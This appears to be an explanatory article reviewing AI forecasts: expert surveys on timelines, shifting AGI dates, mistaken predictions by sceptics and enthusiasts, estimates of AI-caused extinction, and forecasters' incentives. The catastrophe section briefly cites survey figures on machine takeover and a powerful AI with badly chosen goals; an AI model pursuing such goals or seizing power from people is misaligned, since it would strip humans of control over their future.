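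VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reported that researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey estimated AI would take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and 27 years to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof three years later, but humans helped and the proof addressed an easier version of the problem, so the forecast hasn't clearly failed. In November 2026, VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* reported that AI had helped produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, another Millennium Prize problem.

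*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked a more lenient question, and its median expert saw a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is 4% a year. A plausible case came within the first year.

The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizons became outdated even faster. On 20 April 2026, the longest task that any model could complete with 80% success took people about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR added a model that reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. This increase was over 80% of what the median expert had expected by the end of December.

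The forecast dates in AI Impacts' surveys have also kept moving closer. The median for machines that can do every task was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. Experts who expect to choose an earlier date soon should choose it now, so repeated moves in one direction suggest that the earlier forecasts gave too little weight to rapid progress. But 12 of the 19 years' change came in the 2023 survey, the first after the release of ChatGPT, so nobody can safely extrapolate the trend.

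Some critics were too confident as well. In 2022, LeCun said that even "GPT-5000" wouldn't know that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. Marcus published the essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released. His complaint that models make things up has held up better than his claim that deep learning was hitting a wall.

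### Forecasts that were too fast

In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still hiring radiologists long after 2021.

Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. In October 2025 even the best agent failed at nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Because his forecast named no test, Musk could reply that freelance work doesn't measure how smart an AI is.

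The *State of AI Report 2026*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends its forecasts for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, points out that the report gives no definition, so nobody can say what would make the forecast correct. The report does grade its past predictions, and it rated two of the previous year's ten correct, five partly correct and three wrong.

The team behind the scenario *AI 2027* has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had, largely because the team expected AI to speed up research less before that point. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the dates slightly closer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion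 Will Happen in 2027 After All".

In these examples, the sceptics were mostly wrong about which tests models would pass, while the enthusiasts were mostly wrong about how soon machines would do people's work. GPT-6 Astra shows the same gap between tests and work in late 2026, solving nearly all of FrontierMath but failing at most freelance projects. Famous forecasts aren't a fair sample of either group, though, because people remember striking mistakes.

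### Estimates of catastrophe

AI Impacts also asked how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of about 18%. The question covers more than a machine takeover, since people could also lose power gradually. More respondents were seriously worried about AI spreading false information (83%) than about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46%).

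Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, but Grace argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods. Portfolio also describes a separate study of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. That result is compatible with the 2023 survey's, because someone can see a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about something else.

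Some people inside the companies give higher figures. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Anthropic's head of alignment, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg estimated it at 60% to 80%, others said it was low, and others thought nobody knew enough to estimate it.

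### What the forecasters have to gain

AI companies need investors and customers, and a forecast of imminent AGI attracts both. The Economist, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes, suspected that some of the grandest claims were made "with at least one eye on marketing". Warnings of extinction are harder to explain as advertising, because they invite regulation, though they also make a product sound powerful.

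Ordinary employees share their executives' optimism. In *The AI expectations gap*, Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. Staff may be less neutral than the public, because they benefit if the company succeeds and because people who doubt the technology are less likely to apply for a job there. Staff may also be better informed, because they use models that outsiders can't see.

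Critics have interests too, though this doesn't make their arguments wrong. LeCun is executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company built around his alternative to language models. Marcus has a public reputation as a sceptic and would lose face by changing his mind. Academics, who made up most of the AAAI sample, can't afford the largest training runs and have a professional reason to hope progress will depend on new ideas.

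### Opinion where tests exist

In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% of respondents said AI could already improve itself with little human involvement. METR's assessment of Anthropic found that people still direct most of the research there. A direct examination like METR's should count for more than a survey, even a much larger one, on what AI can do now.

Expert opinion is more useful on questions that no test covers, such as whether skill in mathematics will carry over to strategy or how quickly institutions will adapt, but even there it is only a rough guide. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had shortened their estimates and none seemed especially reliable. It concluded that the forecasts neither establish nor rule out that AGI will arrive soon.

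Forecasts are more useful when they are tied to something people can observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study on whether AI progress that took six years, from 2018 to 2024, could soon take only two. AI forecasting experts gave this a median probability of 20%, and superforecasters gave it 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% if AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, a condition that testers can check.
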